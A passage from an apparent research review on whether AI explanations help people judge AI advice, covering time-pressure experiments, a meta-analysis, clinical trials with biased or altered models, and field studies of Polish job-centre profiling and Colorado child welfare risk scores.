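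The difference may be due to when people saw the AI's advice. Rastogi and colleagues showed it at the start, so people began from the AI's answer and needed time to move away from it. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, people began from their own answer, which they generally stuck to, and needed time to move towards the AI's. In both cases, a shortage of time would keep people near their starting point. The pathologists fit this pattern too. They had given their own estimates two weeks earlier and were unlikely to remember all 20, so the AI's figure was the fresher starting point, and the countdown kept them closer to it.

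The results from the alien puzzles fit less well with the idea that a shortage of time keeps people with their own answers. People who answered first followed somewhat more poor advice with timers than without (44 per cent against 36). But the timers limited both stages at once, and people who rushed their first answer may have had little faith in it.

So asking for the caseworker's view first does not guarantee a better decision in a busy office. When time is short, it may make caseworkers prone to keeping their own mistakes rather than the AI's. That could still be worthwhile when the caseworker has information the model lacks, such as who made the referrals.

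### Five seconds on an explanation

All the experiments above limited how long people had. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) instead let people take as long as they liked and recorded how long they took. They had set out to compare ways of presenting explanations, but changed course when they saw how little time people spent on the explanations.

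Participants read the records of 15 Portuguese university students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Depending on their group, participants saw either no explanation or the same feature attributions presented as coloured highlights on the student's data, a bar chart or a written text.

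The analysis covers 283 people. In 44.8 per cent of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. In the second round, the researchers also hid a request inside one of the explanations for readers to pick the wrong answer to show that they were paying attention. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent missed this request.

Judging by their answers, most participants seem to have been trying. They chose correctly 65.5 per cent of the time on their own and 72.3 per cent of the time after seeing the AI's suggestion. The quickest final answers were the most accurate.

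| Time taken over the final choice | Correct final choices |
|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 seconds | 72.7% |
| Over 20 seconds | 66.8% |

This does not mean that reading an explanation makes people worse at the task, because people choose how long to spend and spend longer on hard cases. In a hypothetical example, people get 85 per cent of easy cases right when they answer quickly and 90 per cent when they answer slowly. For hard cases, the figures are 55 and 60 per cent. Taking longer helps with both kinds of case, but if four-fifths of the quick answers are on easy cases and four-fifths of the slow ones are on hard cases, 79 per cent of the quick answers will be correct, compared with 66 per cent of the slow ones.

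Cases were probably easy at the final choice because the AI agreed. People took 54 per cent as long when it agreed as when it disagreed. Agreement is also a good sign that an answer is correct. If the people were right 65.5 per cent of the time, the AI was right 73.3 per cent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, both would be right in 48 per cent of cases and both wrong in 9 per cent. An answer they agreed on would therefore be right 84 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, people would have ended up right only about 55 per cent of the time, given how often they switched to the AI's answer. People could thus do well by moving on quickly whenever the AI confirmed their view, as they would if they were weighing effort against benefit.

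The 9 per cent figure is a concern because when a caseworker and a model make the same mistake, nothing prompts the caseworker to look at the explanation, and nobody else may look either.

Spillner and colleagues came to doubt their attention test for a related reason. They had hidden the instruction in the easiest case. Every participant who saw that case had already chosen the right answer, and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read on. The researchers now say the instruction was too well hidden and conclude that it tested whether people read every explanation in detail, not whether they took the task seriously. The 87 per cent figure is therefore a fair warning about explanations that confirm what people already think, but it shouldn't be generalised to all explanations.

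People took 1.9 times as long over their final choice with highlights as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with bar charts and 4.0 times as long with text. Bar charts and text also made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it disagreed with them. But despite the extra time, people with no experience of AI who saw the text switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3 per cent of the time) as when it was right (76.7 per cent).

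People who said they had experience with AI did better with the text, switching 51.1 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 36.9 per cent when it was wrong. These comparisons are rough because the groups with charts and text took part in a later round with a different AI model, so the format of the explanation may not be the only cause of the differences.

Time on a page is an imperfect measure of reading. When Truss and colleagues added a language model's text beside charts, their 128 main participants took hardly any longer. In an earlier sample of 63 people who used the same materials, the typical time per page rose by 80 to 158 per cent. The researchers could not explain the difference. Their timer also ran while people entered their ratings, and it would have kept running if someone opened another tab.

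Designers can reduce the time people spend reading explanations, at least on a small scale. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of a language model's recommendations on very small screens. People took longer to pick a recommendation with any kind of explanation than with none, but structured explanations slowed them less than ordinary prose did, apparently without harming their understanding. People were less satisfied with explanations that appeared only when the system rated them useful than with structured ones that were always shown.

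### Varying the time and the explanation together

An experiment on whether explanations help people in a hurry needs at least four conditions: with and without an explanation, each with and without a time limit. Suppose an explanation raises the share of wrong advice that people reject from 50 to 60 per cent without a time limit, but only from 40 to 41 per cent with one. The average over both situations would make the explanation look mildly useful, and only comparing all four figures would show that it barely helps busy people.

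In the master's thesis *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations*, Greinecker (2025) ran an online study in which 239 people looked for Waldo in crowded "Where's Waldo?" pictures, a stand-in for searching a medical scan. An AI suggested whether he was there. Half of the decisions had a time limit. One group saw only the suggestion, while the others also saw the AI's confidence, highlights on the picture, or both. The highlights imitated those of LIME, a feature attribution method that marks the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction.

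| Experiment | Time | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | Timers or none | Always came with the advice |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Ten-second countdown or none | Always came with the advice |
| Rastogi and colleagues (first experiment) | 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds | None |
| Spillner and colleagues | Recorded but not limited | None, highlights, bar chart or text |
| Greinecker | Limit or none | None, confidence, highlights or both |

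The time limit made people less accurate and less confident, and they trusted and followed the AI's suggestions more. The highlights made them faster and also more inclined to follow the AI, but did not increase the number of correct answers.

The extra compliance was mainly on pictures that contained Waldo. People with highlights accepted the AI's answer more often both when it correctly found him and when it missed him. Gains from the correct answers could have cancelled out losses from the wrong ones, which would explain why accuracy stayed the same. In medicine the two would not cancel out, and Greinecker worries about a doctor who accepts an incorrect finding that a patient has no tumour.

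These results suggest that a time limit and a visual explanation can each push people towards the AI's answer. Greinecker's abstract reports the two effects separately, however, so it does not show whether the highlights did more or less harm under the time limit. The highlights were also mock-ups, and anyone who spots the striped jumper can verify the answer to the picture puzzle, whereas a risk score cannot be checked this way.

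Explanations that people can take in at a glance might avoid the problem of time. In *SketchXplain* (2026), Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues used a computer to turn photographs of faces into simple sketches, keeping the lines that mattered most to an AI's judgement of the person's expression. They flashed pictures at 176 people for 33 to 167 milliseconds and asked them which of six expressions and which facial movements, such as a raised eyebrow, they had seen.

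At 33 milliseconds, people identified the AI's answer more often from a sketch than from the original photograph, probably because the photograph contained too much detail to absorb that quickly. With slightly longer exposures, the photograph did best. Heatmaps that only marked the important regions, a very common kind of explanation for images, did worst, and people got no better at reading them with more time. So the form of an explanation can matter a great deal when time is very short.

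But the experiment varied the type of picture and the viewing time, and participants only had to recognise what the picture conveyed, not make a decision with the AI's help. If the AI had mistaken an angry face for a happy one, a good sketch of its reasons might have conveyed "happy" quickly, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people would notice the mistake. Faces are also a special case because everyone has a lifetime's practice in reading them. The researchers left flashed images out of their second study, on skin lesions, because laypeople would first have needed considerable training to recognise the signs of melanoma.

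## Trials of whether explanations improve decisions

An office that buys a risk model gets its scores whether or not staff also see the reasons for them. To measure what the reasons add, a trial has to compare decisions made with scores and reasons to decisions made with the same scores alone. If a trial compares explained scores with no scores, the effect of the explanations can't be separated from the effect of the scores.

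*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 33 studies of tasks where each decision was either right or wrong. People who received advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (about 4,600 participants), but better than people who received advice without explanations by only 0.09 standard deviations (7,706 participants, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

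In one typical experiment, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was about 11 percentage points. On that scale, advice with an explanation raises accuracy by about six points compared with no help, and the explanation accounts for about one of those points. That one point would give a caseworker with forty referrals a day one more correct decision every two or three days.

Even one point may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear assignment to groups or participants dropped after the experiment began. The benefit of explanations was 0.28 standard deviations in studies with a high risk of bias and a statistically insignificant 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall benefit fell to 0.07 (p = 0.06).

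The kind of explanation made no clear difference to performance. Feature attributions improved it by 0.11 standard deviations and similar examples by 0.07, while counterfactuals lowered it by 0.02, but these differences could be due to chance. Five unusual results among the 68 comparisons accounted for most of the variation between studies. When Haag removed them, the average hardly changed and the remaining results were largely consistent.

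The meta-analysis covers accuracy but not time, so a busy office can't use it to judge whether an extra point of accuracy is worth the time spent reading explanations. It also leaves out experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, a common design in medical research.

### Predicting reoffending and income

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) shows why it matters to compare explained advice with unexplained advice. In its experiment, 150 online workers predicted whether real American defendants had reoffended within two years, and another 150 judged from census data whether people had a high income. In each group, 50 people had no AI, 50 saw an AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an explanation.

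The explanation was a short rule called an anchor, which lists a few facts about the person that should be enough to determine the prediction, whatever the other details are. An invented example is "if the person is under 25 and has more than three earlier offences, predict that they will reoffend". Participants practised on ten cases, decided 50 more, and found out after each one whether they had been right.

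On the income task, where the AI was right about 84 per cent of the time, both groups with AI did better than the group without it, but the explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, the three groups did not differ significantly. There was less room for the AI to improve decisions there, since it was right about 69 per cent of the time and people without it were right 63.7 per cent of the time.

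The researchers note that the income results would have looked like a success for explanations if they had left out the group that saw only predictions.

Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they noticed some of its errors. The explanation did not significantly help them do this. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI advice were more accurate than the AI, and ten of those 14 had no explanation.

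People with explanations did not take significantly longer to decide, either. They may have understood the rule quickly, or ignored it, as many participants in Spillner and colleagues' study seem to have done.

An experiment with 50 people in each group could easily miss a small benefit. A trial needs about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 standard deviations. A finding of "no significant difference" in the smaller experiment is therefore compatible with both Haag's result and no effect.

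*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a small benefit in an experiment with explanations in ordinary language. The explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 33), so someone who would otherwise be right 70 per cent of the time would be right 73 per cent of the time. The researchers caution that this is not evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

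### Giving up a correct judgement

An explanation could leave average accuracy unchanged by correcting some mistakes and causing others. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) counted the corrected and newly caused mistakes separately. They asked 200 online participants whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants made a first judgement, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their minds. About half also saw SHAP scores for the answer. The AI was originally 98 per cent accurate, so the researchers altered its input data until it was wrong half the time.

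On average, each participant gave up 1.0 correct judgements to follow wrong advice and corrected 0.6 wrong judgements by following right advice. The published correlations imply that people with explanations gave up about 1.1 correct judgements and people without them about 0.8. This difference could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.14), so the direct comparison doesn't establish that explanations make people give up correct judgements.

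Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and that people who found it transparent trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result. People with those attitudes gave up more correct judgements. In the statistical model, the direct effect of transparency was to reduce the number of correct judgements people gave up (a coefficient of −0.255), but its indirect effects through trust (0.211) and responsibility (0.217) were larger in total, for a net increase of 0.173.

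The researchers randomised only the first link in this chain. Participants rated the AI's transparency, competence and responsibility after finishing all 12 cars, so people who had followed its advice may have rated it highly to justify doing so.

The link with responsibility is still plausible. A caseworker who sees a decision as the model's has less to lose personally from missing an error, which lowers L in the inequality for whether an explanation is worth reading. An explanation that makes the model seem like a competent colleague could therefore discourage people from reading the next one.

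### Clinicians and a biased model

Clinicians can check advice against more knowledge than online workers pricing cars can. In a trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, a team led by Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, tested whether explanations help clinicians resist a systematically biased model. The trial included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

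Clinicians completed an online survey of nine vignettes, each briefly describing a patient with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, according to The Hospitalist, and clinicians judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two vignettes came without AI, to measure baseline accuracy, and six came with AI predictions. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see explanations as well.

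Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from a biased one. The explanations for the biased model showed that it relied on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness. Jabbour expected clinicians to notice this and disregard that model's predictions.

| Advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline, all clinicians) | 73.0% | – |
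| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that explanations recovered 2.2 of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

One possible reason is that clinicians didn't know what to look for. Two-thirds were unaware that AI could be biased by patients' demographics. Participants worked in general hospital medicine, and Jabbour's team acknowledged that other clinicians might have understood the explanations better.

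Another possible reason is that a clinician who noticed the fault would still have had to work out what was wrong with the patient. Fok and Weld give the same reason for feature attributions in general.

### Where intensive-care doctors looked

The vignette trial recorded clinicians' answers but not whether they had looked at the explanations. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used cameras mounted on glasses to track where 19 intensive-care doctors looked as they each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The sessions took place in a hospital's simulation suite, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse.

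The doctor first chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed an AI's recommended doses and four explanations, which covered the factors that mattered most, the most influential past cases, the predicted effect on mortality, and how much better the recommendation was than the alternatives. The doctor could then change their doses. Two of the six recommendations were dangerously high or low.

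Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. The researchers attribute the difference almost entirely to the recommendation itself. Doctors fixated on each explanation about 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, which was not a significant difference. If they had been using the explanations to decide whether to reject the advice, the increase would probably have been clearer.

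The experiment included only 19 doctors, so it could have missed an effect. If the averages apply to each of the four explanations, the explanations together account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or about 29%.

How much doctors looked at the AI screen was not strongly related to how far the advice changed their doses. They rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings did not match how much they had looked at each explanation.

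The design made it hard for explanations to help. For a given patient, the researchers showed the same four explanations whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so doctors who largely ignored them lost little. The results show that doctors can respond to unsafe advice without paying much more attention to explanations. The study did not test how doctors would respond to an explanation that exposed the error.

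### Heatmaps that halved the errors

The most favourable clinical result comes from *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026). Six breast radiologists in Milan read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with the recommendation plus a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it.

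The AI recommended grades on a scale similar to BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers secretly shifted 30 per cent of these recommendations by one grade, enough to make them wrong but still plausible, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Radiologists saw the AI's grade before making their own judgement in half of the altered cases, and in the rest they judged first and could then revise.

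| Altered cases in which the AI misled the radiologist | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's grade first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Judged first | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Heatmaps helped the least experienced radiologists most. When these radiologists saw the AI's grade before making their own judgement, it misled them in 41.7 per cent of altered cases without heatmaps and 20.0 per cent with them. Among the most experienced, heatmaps reduced the figure from 30.0 per cent to about 17 per cent. Having radiologists make a judgement before seeing the AI's grade made little difference, although the researchers still recommend it as a safeguard.

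These effects are large and the errors mattered in practice, but each experience group had only two people. For the two junior radiologists, the fall from 41.7 to 20.0 per cent was a fall from 25 misleading cases to 12. Pesapane and colleagues' statistical model, which adjusts for other influences, estimates that the odds of being misled were 44 per cent lower when the AI's grade came first, while the raw counts imply 62 per cent.

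The radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the last round, after seeing every mammogram twice. A month is long enough to forget most images, but they may still have become better at the task or warier of the AI.

The researchers created the errors by changing the AI's grade after the model had produced it, which may also have made the heatmaps more useful. If the heatmap still came from the original calculation, a radiologist could have used it to see that the altered grade didn't fit. When a model makes a real mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation and may make the mistake look reasonable.

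Even when radiologists saw heatmaps, the AI misled them in nearly one in five altered cases. The researchers suggest that the radiologists may have misread the heatmaps, given too much weight to the AI's confidence, or taken shortcuts when pressed for time.

Other specialists gained less. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans under the same conditions, in the same order. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with a heatmap. The last increase was not significant.

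### Skin conditions and what experts bring

Expertise could make explanations more useful, because experts can tell good reasons from bad ones, or less useful, because experts have less to learn. A dermatology study that gave lay people and physicians explanations written by a language model found some support for both possibilities. Lay people were more easily persuaded by wrong advice than physicians were. Digital Health Insights reports that the explanations did not improve physicians' accuracy significantly more than the AI's prediction alone did, but they made physicians' confidence better match whether they were right.

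A busy clinician could benefit a good deal from judging more accurately how confident to be in each diagnosis. A doctor who knows which diagnoses are uncertain can spend more time on those patients or refer them to a specialist. An experiment that counts only correct answers to a fixed set of cases would not measure this benefit.

Specialists don't always benefit from explanations, even in their own field. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed data from expert dermatologists and found that explained advice did not improve on advice alone. Their accuracy rose by three percentage points when the dermatologist and the AI judged each case separately and another person settled any disagreement. The reanalysis included 16 sets of explained advice across several tasks, and this method was more accurate than 11 of them, about as accurate as two and less accurate than three. The method doesn't require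 anyone to read an explanation, but disagreements take up a second person's time.

Experience seems to protect people somewhat from wrong advice, though experts still often follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

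### Why the trials disagree

The task seems to matter more than the format of the explanation. Heatmaps helped the breast radiologists a lot, but did little for the neurosurgeons or the clinicians with a biased model. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that domain experts in a manufacturing task had a median error rate five times lower with heatmaps than with unexplained AI. A drop of that ratio can be small in absolute terms, for instance from 5 errors in 100 to 1, but may still be valuable in quality control.

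A heatmap on a manufactured part shows an inspector where to look, and the inspector can probably see whether there is a defect there. A breast radiologist can similarly examine a marked area of a mammogram. Acute respiratory failure is different because the diagnosis depends on the patient's history and test results as well as the X-ray, so no single area of the X-ray is enough to make it.

Explanations can also help by showing people evidence they would not have thought to use. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on detecting deceptive text and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. Most people have little idea which words are typical of a fake review, so highlighting those words may give them new information. Experienced caseworkers already know that repeated referrals are a warning sign, so highlighting those referrals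 may add little.

Some of the disagreement may come from how often the AI was right. Suppose an explanation merely persuades, making people 5 percentage points more likely to follow advice whether it is right or wrong. If a is the share of advice that is right and there are two possible answers, accuracy changes by

5 × a − 5 × (1 − a) = 5 × (2a − 1) percentage points

| Experiment | Advice that was right | Change in accuracy from persuasion alone |
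|---|---|---|
| Strep throat screening | 100% | +5.0 points |
| Alufaisan and colleagues, income | 84% | +3.4 points |
| Alufaisan and colleagues, reoffending | 69% | +1.9 points |
| Matschak and colleagues | 50% | 0 |

The first row refers to *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, which found a benefit but, as its researchers acknowledge, included only cases where the advice was correct. The 5-point effect is hypothetical, and none of these experiments found exactly that. But an explanation that made people 5 points more likely to follow any advice, without helping them tell whether it was right, would look helpful in the strep throat study and useless in the car-price experiment. Trials therefore need to report results for right and wrong advice separately, as the mammography study did for its altered cases.

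Differences in feedback may also explain some of the disagreement. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to what people learn while working with AI. It reports tentative evidence that people do better with AI when they find out whether their decisions were right, especially if they also have explanations. But Alufaisan and colleagues gave feedback after every decision and found no clear benefit from explanations, so feedback is evidently not enough by itself. In child protection, feedback may take two years to arrive, and an agency that does not investigate a family may never learn what an investigation would have found.

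### From a vignette to a working shift

The clinical trials differ from a working shift in ways that could make explanations look either more or less useful than they are. Clinicians in an online survey have no patient waiting and face no consequences for mistakes. They may read an explanation less carefully than they would for a real patient, or more carefully because nothing else competes for their attention. The editorial published with Jabbour's study suggested that the usual time pressure would make clinicians' errors worse. Rosbach and colleagues ran one of the few tests of that idea in professionals, an experiment in which pathologists worked under a countdown.

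In practice, clinicians can also catch errors without an explanation. Nagendran et al. note that even their simulation suite left out watching a patient over time and discussing the case with colleagues. A doctor who doubts a recommended dose can start with a smaller one and see how the patient responds.

Errors are also much more common in these experiments than in practice. The AI's grade was wrong in at least 30 per cent of the mammograms, and half of the mammograms showed cancer. Pesapane and colleagues say their results show the direction of the effect but do not estimate how often radiologists are misled at work. When errors are rare, radiologists have less reason to check the AI. Dratsch and colleagues imitated this by making the first ten suggestions correct, which may be one reason later wrong suggestions misled so many of their radiologists.

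Whether heatmaps are worth using depends partly on how long they take to read. As a rough calculation, suppose an AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 mammograms, and radiologists who see its grade first are misled at the same rates as in the study. They would follow about 18 of the wrong grades without heatmaps and about 9 with them. If each heatmap takes ten seconds to read, all 1,000 take 167 minutes, or about 18 minutes for each error avoided. That may be a good use of time if some of those errors are missed cancers. If each heatmap takes a minute, avoiding one error takes nearly two hours, which a radiologist with a full list would have to take from something else.

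## Observation of caseworkers and clinicians at work

In an experiment, a researcher decides what people see and for how long. At work, people also answer to supervisors, fill in forms, consult colleagues and deal with the consequences of their decisions. Researchers can watch them, interview them and read their records to find out whether anyone uses the information on the screen, and why a person who doubts the computer might accept its answer anyway.

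### Sorting unemployed people in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three "profiles". Profile I offered mainly help with finding a vacancy. Profile II offered the widest choice of help, including training and subsidised jobs, and carried penalties for people who did not cooperate. Profile III offered very little.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, reconstructed the system from ministry documents and interviews. It had 24 questions. The software took eight of the answers, such as age and education, from existing records. A caseworker chose the other 16 from fixed lists while interviewing the unemployed person. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 options, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

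Each answer or combination of answers earned between 0 and 8 points, with more points meaning that the person seemed harder to employ. The software added up the points under two headings, how far the person was from getting a job and how ready they were to work. It then multiplied the totals by coefficients and compared the result with fixed boundaries. The caseworker saw the recommended profile but not the formula.

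Caseworkers could choose a different profile but had to justify it. They changed the result in fewer than 4 per cent of cases. AlgorithmWatch cites early statistics that put the figure at just under 1 per cent.

Such low figures may overstate caseworkers' reliance on the algorithm, because the official count of corrections misses cases in which they worked around it without openly correcting it. Caseworkers had supplied two-thirds of the answers themselves, and some chose answers that would produce the profile they wanted. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found such workarounds among staff who were critical of the algorithm and reluctant to override it. *Human in the loop*, the Austrian Academy of Sciences' announcement of a talk by Sztandar-Sztanderska, nevertheless describes the Polish evidence in terms of overreliance.

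The interview left caseworkers plenty of room for judgement. One question asked what the person could do to improve their chances of finding work, and the options included moving house and working without a contract. According to the ministry's handbook for job centres, every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" was a sign of a good attitude. If someone said they might move for the right job, the caseworker had to decide whether that counted as being prepared to move. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018) notes that no legal rules guided such judgements.

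To steer a result, a caseworker needs at least a rough idea of which answers affect it. Some Polish caseworkers therefore seem to have gained a working knowledge of the algorithm without access to its formula, perhaps from the handbook or from seeing many results.

With access to the full formula, a caseworker could have seen that a client was two points over a boundary between profiles, but not that officials had put the boundary there to share out a budget. Ministry officials had tested different versions of the formula until about 60 per cent of unemployed people fell into profile II and 20 per cent into each of the other two. They later changed the target to 70 per cent for profile II and 15 per cent for each of the others. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found no statistical analysis of what people in each profile needed or of their chances of finding work.

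The formula became public only after a Polish digital rights group, the Panoptykon Foundation, won a court case in 2016. AlgorithmWatch says publishing the formula helped unemployed people understand the system and, in some cases, game it. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in law which data the system used, and the government abolished profiling in 2019.

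### Time, authority, training and incentive

Polish caseworkers mostly lacked the time to consider the recommendations in detail, according to AlgorithmWatch, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Extra time alone might therefore change very little, because a caseworker who worked out that profile III was wrong for a client could still be afraid to change it.

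*How Context Matters* (2025), a mixed-methods study of the Polish system, groups the influences on caseworkers' checks under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The system's history suggests how each could matter. On policy, the ministry called the algorithm advisory but also wanted job centres to decide more uniformly. On organisation, local offices had their own habits, and in many of them the computer in effect made the decision. Professionalism includes whether caseworkers regard the decision as their own judgement or as a form to complete. On technology, caseworkers could not see the formula and had to give a justification only if they disagreed with the algorithm.

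These influences can leave a caseworker short of several different things, and each shortage needs its own remedy.

| What caseworkers lacked | Evidence from Poland | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | They could seldom consider a recommendation in detail | Fewer clients per caseworker, or fewer questions |
| Authority | They had the final say on paper but feared their supervisors | Managers who back reasonable corrections |
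| Training | The handbook covered the questions, but the formula was secret | Disclosure, with practice on wrong results |
| Incentive | Only a disagreement needed a justification | Justifications for a sample of agreements too |

Disclosing the formula would have addressed only part of the training problem. Caseworkers were sceptical without it. In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. The evidence does not show how much the shortages of training, time and authority each contributed, because nobody gave some offices more time and others more authority. Interviews may also be misleading, since a caseworker who is afraid of a supervisor may find it easier to say that there was no time.

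### Child welfare teams and their scores

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decided whether to investigate each one. Interviews, by contrast, depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

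The county had just introduced a risk model much like the one in Zytek and colleagues' study, with the same scale from 1 to 20. The county gave randomly chosen teams access to the score. These teams were supposed to discuss the report first, then look at the score and take it into account. The screen also showed a chart of how often children with each score enter care, but it gave no reasons for the score.

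The teams spent an average of 12.15 minutes on each report, with a range of 1 to 40 minutes. They spent about 3 minutes reading about the family's past, 4.5 minutes reading the new report and just under 3 minutes on the first discussion. That left less than two minutes for everything else, including the score.

When the score matched their decision, the caseworkers said so and moved on, never questioning the score. They found scores in the middle of the scale unhelpful. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me," and another described middling scores as useless.

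The teams talked most about scores that surprised them, usually to explain why they thought the score was wrong. They thought the model lacked context and gave too much weight to a family's history and to particular risk factors such as alcohol. One team decided not to investigate a family with a score of 19 because the agency had already looked into the earlier concerns. The teams sometimes made a game of guessing the score, and they consistently expected a family with a long history to get a high one.

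Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16, it took a second look at cuts that a doctor might not have been able to rule out as abuse. In the other, a team saw a score of 20 and alerted colleagues already working with the family.

Across the transcripts, the score did not significantly predict whether a team investigated (a coefficient of −0.02 per point, standard error 0.04), but the estimate is too imprecise to show that the two were unrelated. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.06, so a score ten points higher could go with anything from 62 per cent lower odds of an investigation to about 80 per cent higher odds. The caseworkers also knew that researchers would study the recordings, which may have made them more careful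 than usual.

### A sensible shortcut with a misreading in it

A team with two minutes can save time, without losing much information, by paying attention only to extreme scores. Suppose that one in ten of all reported children enters care within two years, and that 9 per cent of children with a score of 12 do. The team would then learn almost nothing from a 12. Children with a score of 20 had a 35 per cent chance of entering care, so a 20 would more than triple the team's estimate.

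The teams misjudged which scores meant middling risk. One team was unsure about a complicated report, saw a score of 8, and found it as inconclusive as their own discussion. Although 8 looks middling on a scale that runs to 20, it was a fairly clear sign of low risk, because children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 per cent chance of entering care. The chart on the same screen showed this and would have taken a few seconds to read, but the caseworkers never discussed its percentages in any of the transcripts.

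A low score would not have shown that the child was safe, because the model does not use the new report and a child with no history can still be in danger. The caseworkers understood this limitation well. Their training had covered it, and one pointed out that the score could not reflect a child's recent injury.

They were less clear about the data the model did use. Several expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, though the model used no criminal records. One explained a low score by saying the family's only history was a drink-driving charge, which was not in the model's data. All of them had attended a compulsory three-hour training session, but some admitted they had not read the training materials.

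A panel of reasons might have corrected the mistake about criminal records, since they would not have appeared in it. But the teams might also have left the panel out of their discussions, as they did the chart, even though the chart was available, short and relevant. Their selective attention seems like a reasonable habit, but it rested partly on a misunderstanding and kept them from noticing it.

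It is harder to say whether the teams were right to reject the scores that surprised them, because the transcripts end when the teams decide and do not show what happened to the children.

### What caseworkers say, and the work that tools create

In interviews, caseworkers describe themselves as more open to changing their minds. Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, spoke to 13 practitioners in children's services about three decision tools, one in the United States and two in Britain. Snow assumes that public officials satisfice, and coins "artificing" for satisficing with an algorithm's help, in which people combine the tool's advice with their own judgement. Nine of the 13 fitted this description. Ignoring the tool was less common, and simply deferring to it was rare.

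The nine practitioners counted as artificing if they were willing to reconsider a decision because of the tool, even if they changed only two decisions a year. Two of the four sites had also not yet started using their tool in everyday work, so the practitioners there were describing what they expected to do.

Snow lists a solid understanding of the tool among five conditions that seemed to influence how people used it. The others were how they regarded human judgement, whether they saw value in the tool, whether they had a chance to modify it, and whether it matched their expectations. Understanding a tool may plausibly make people use it more thoughtfully, but people who use a tool a lot also come to understand it, and 13 interviews cannot separate these two effects.

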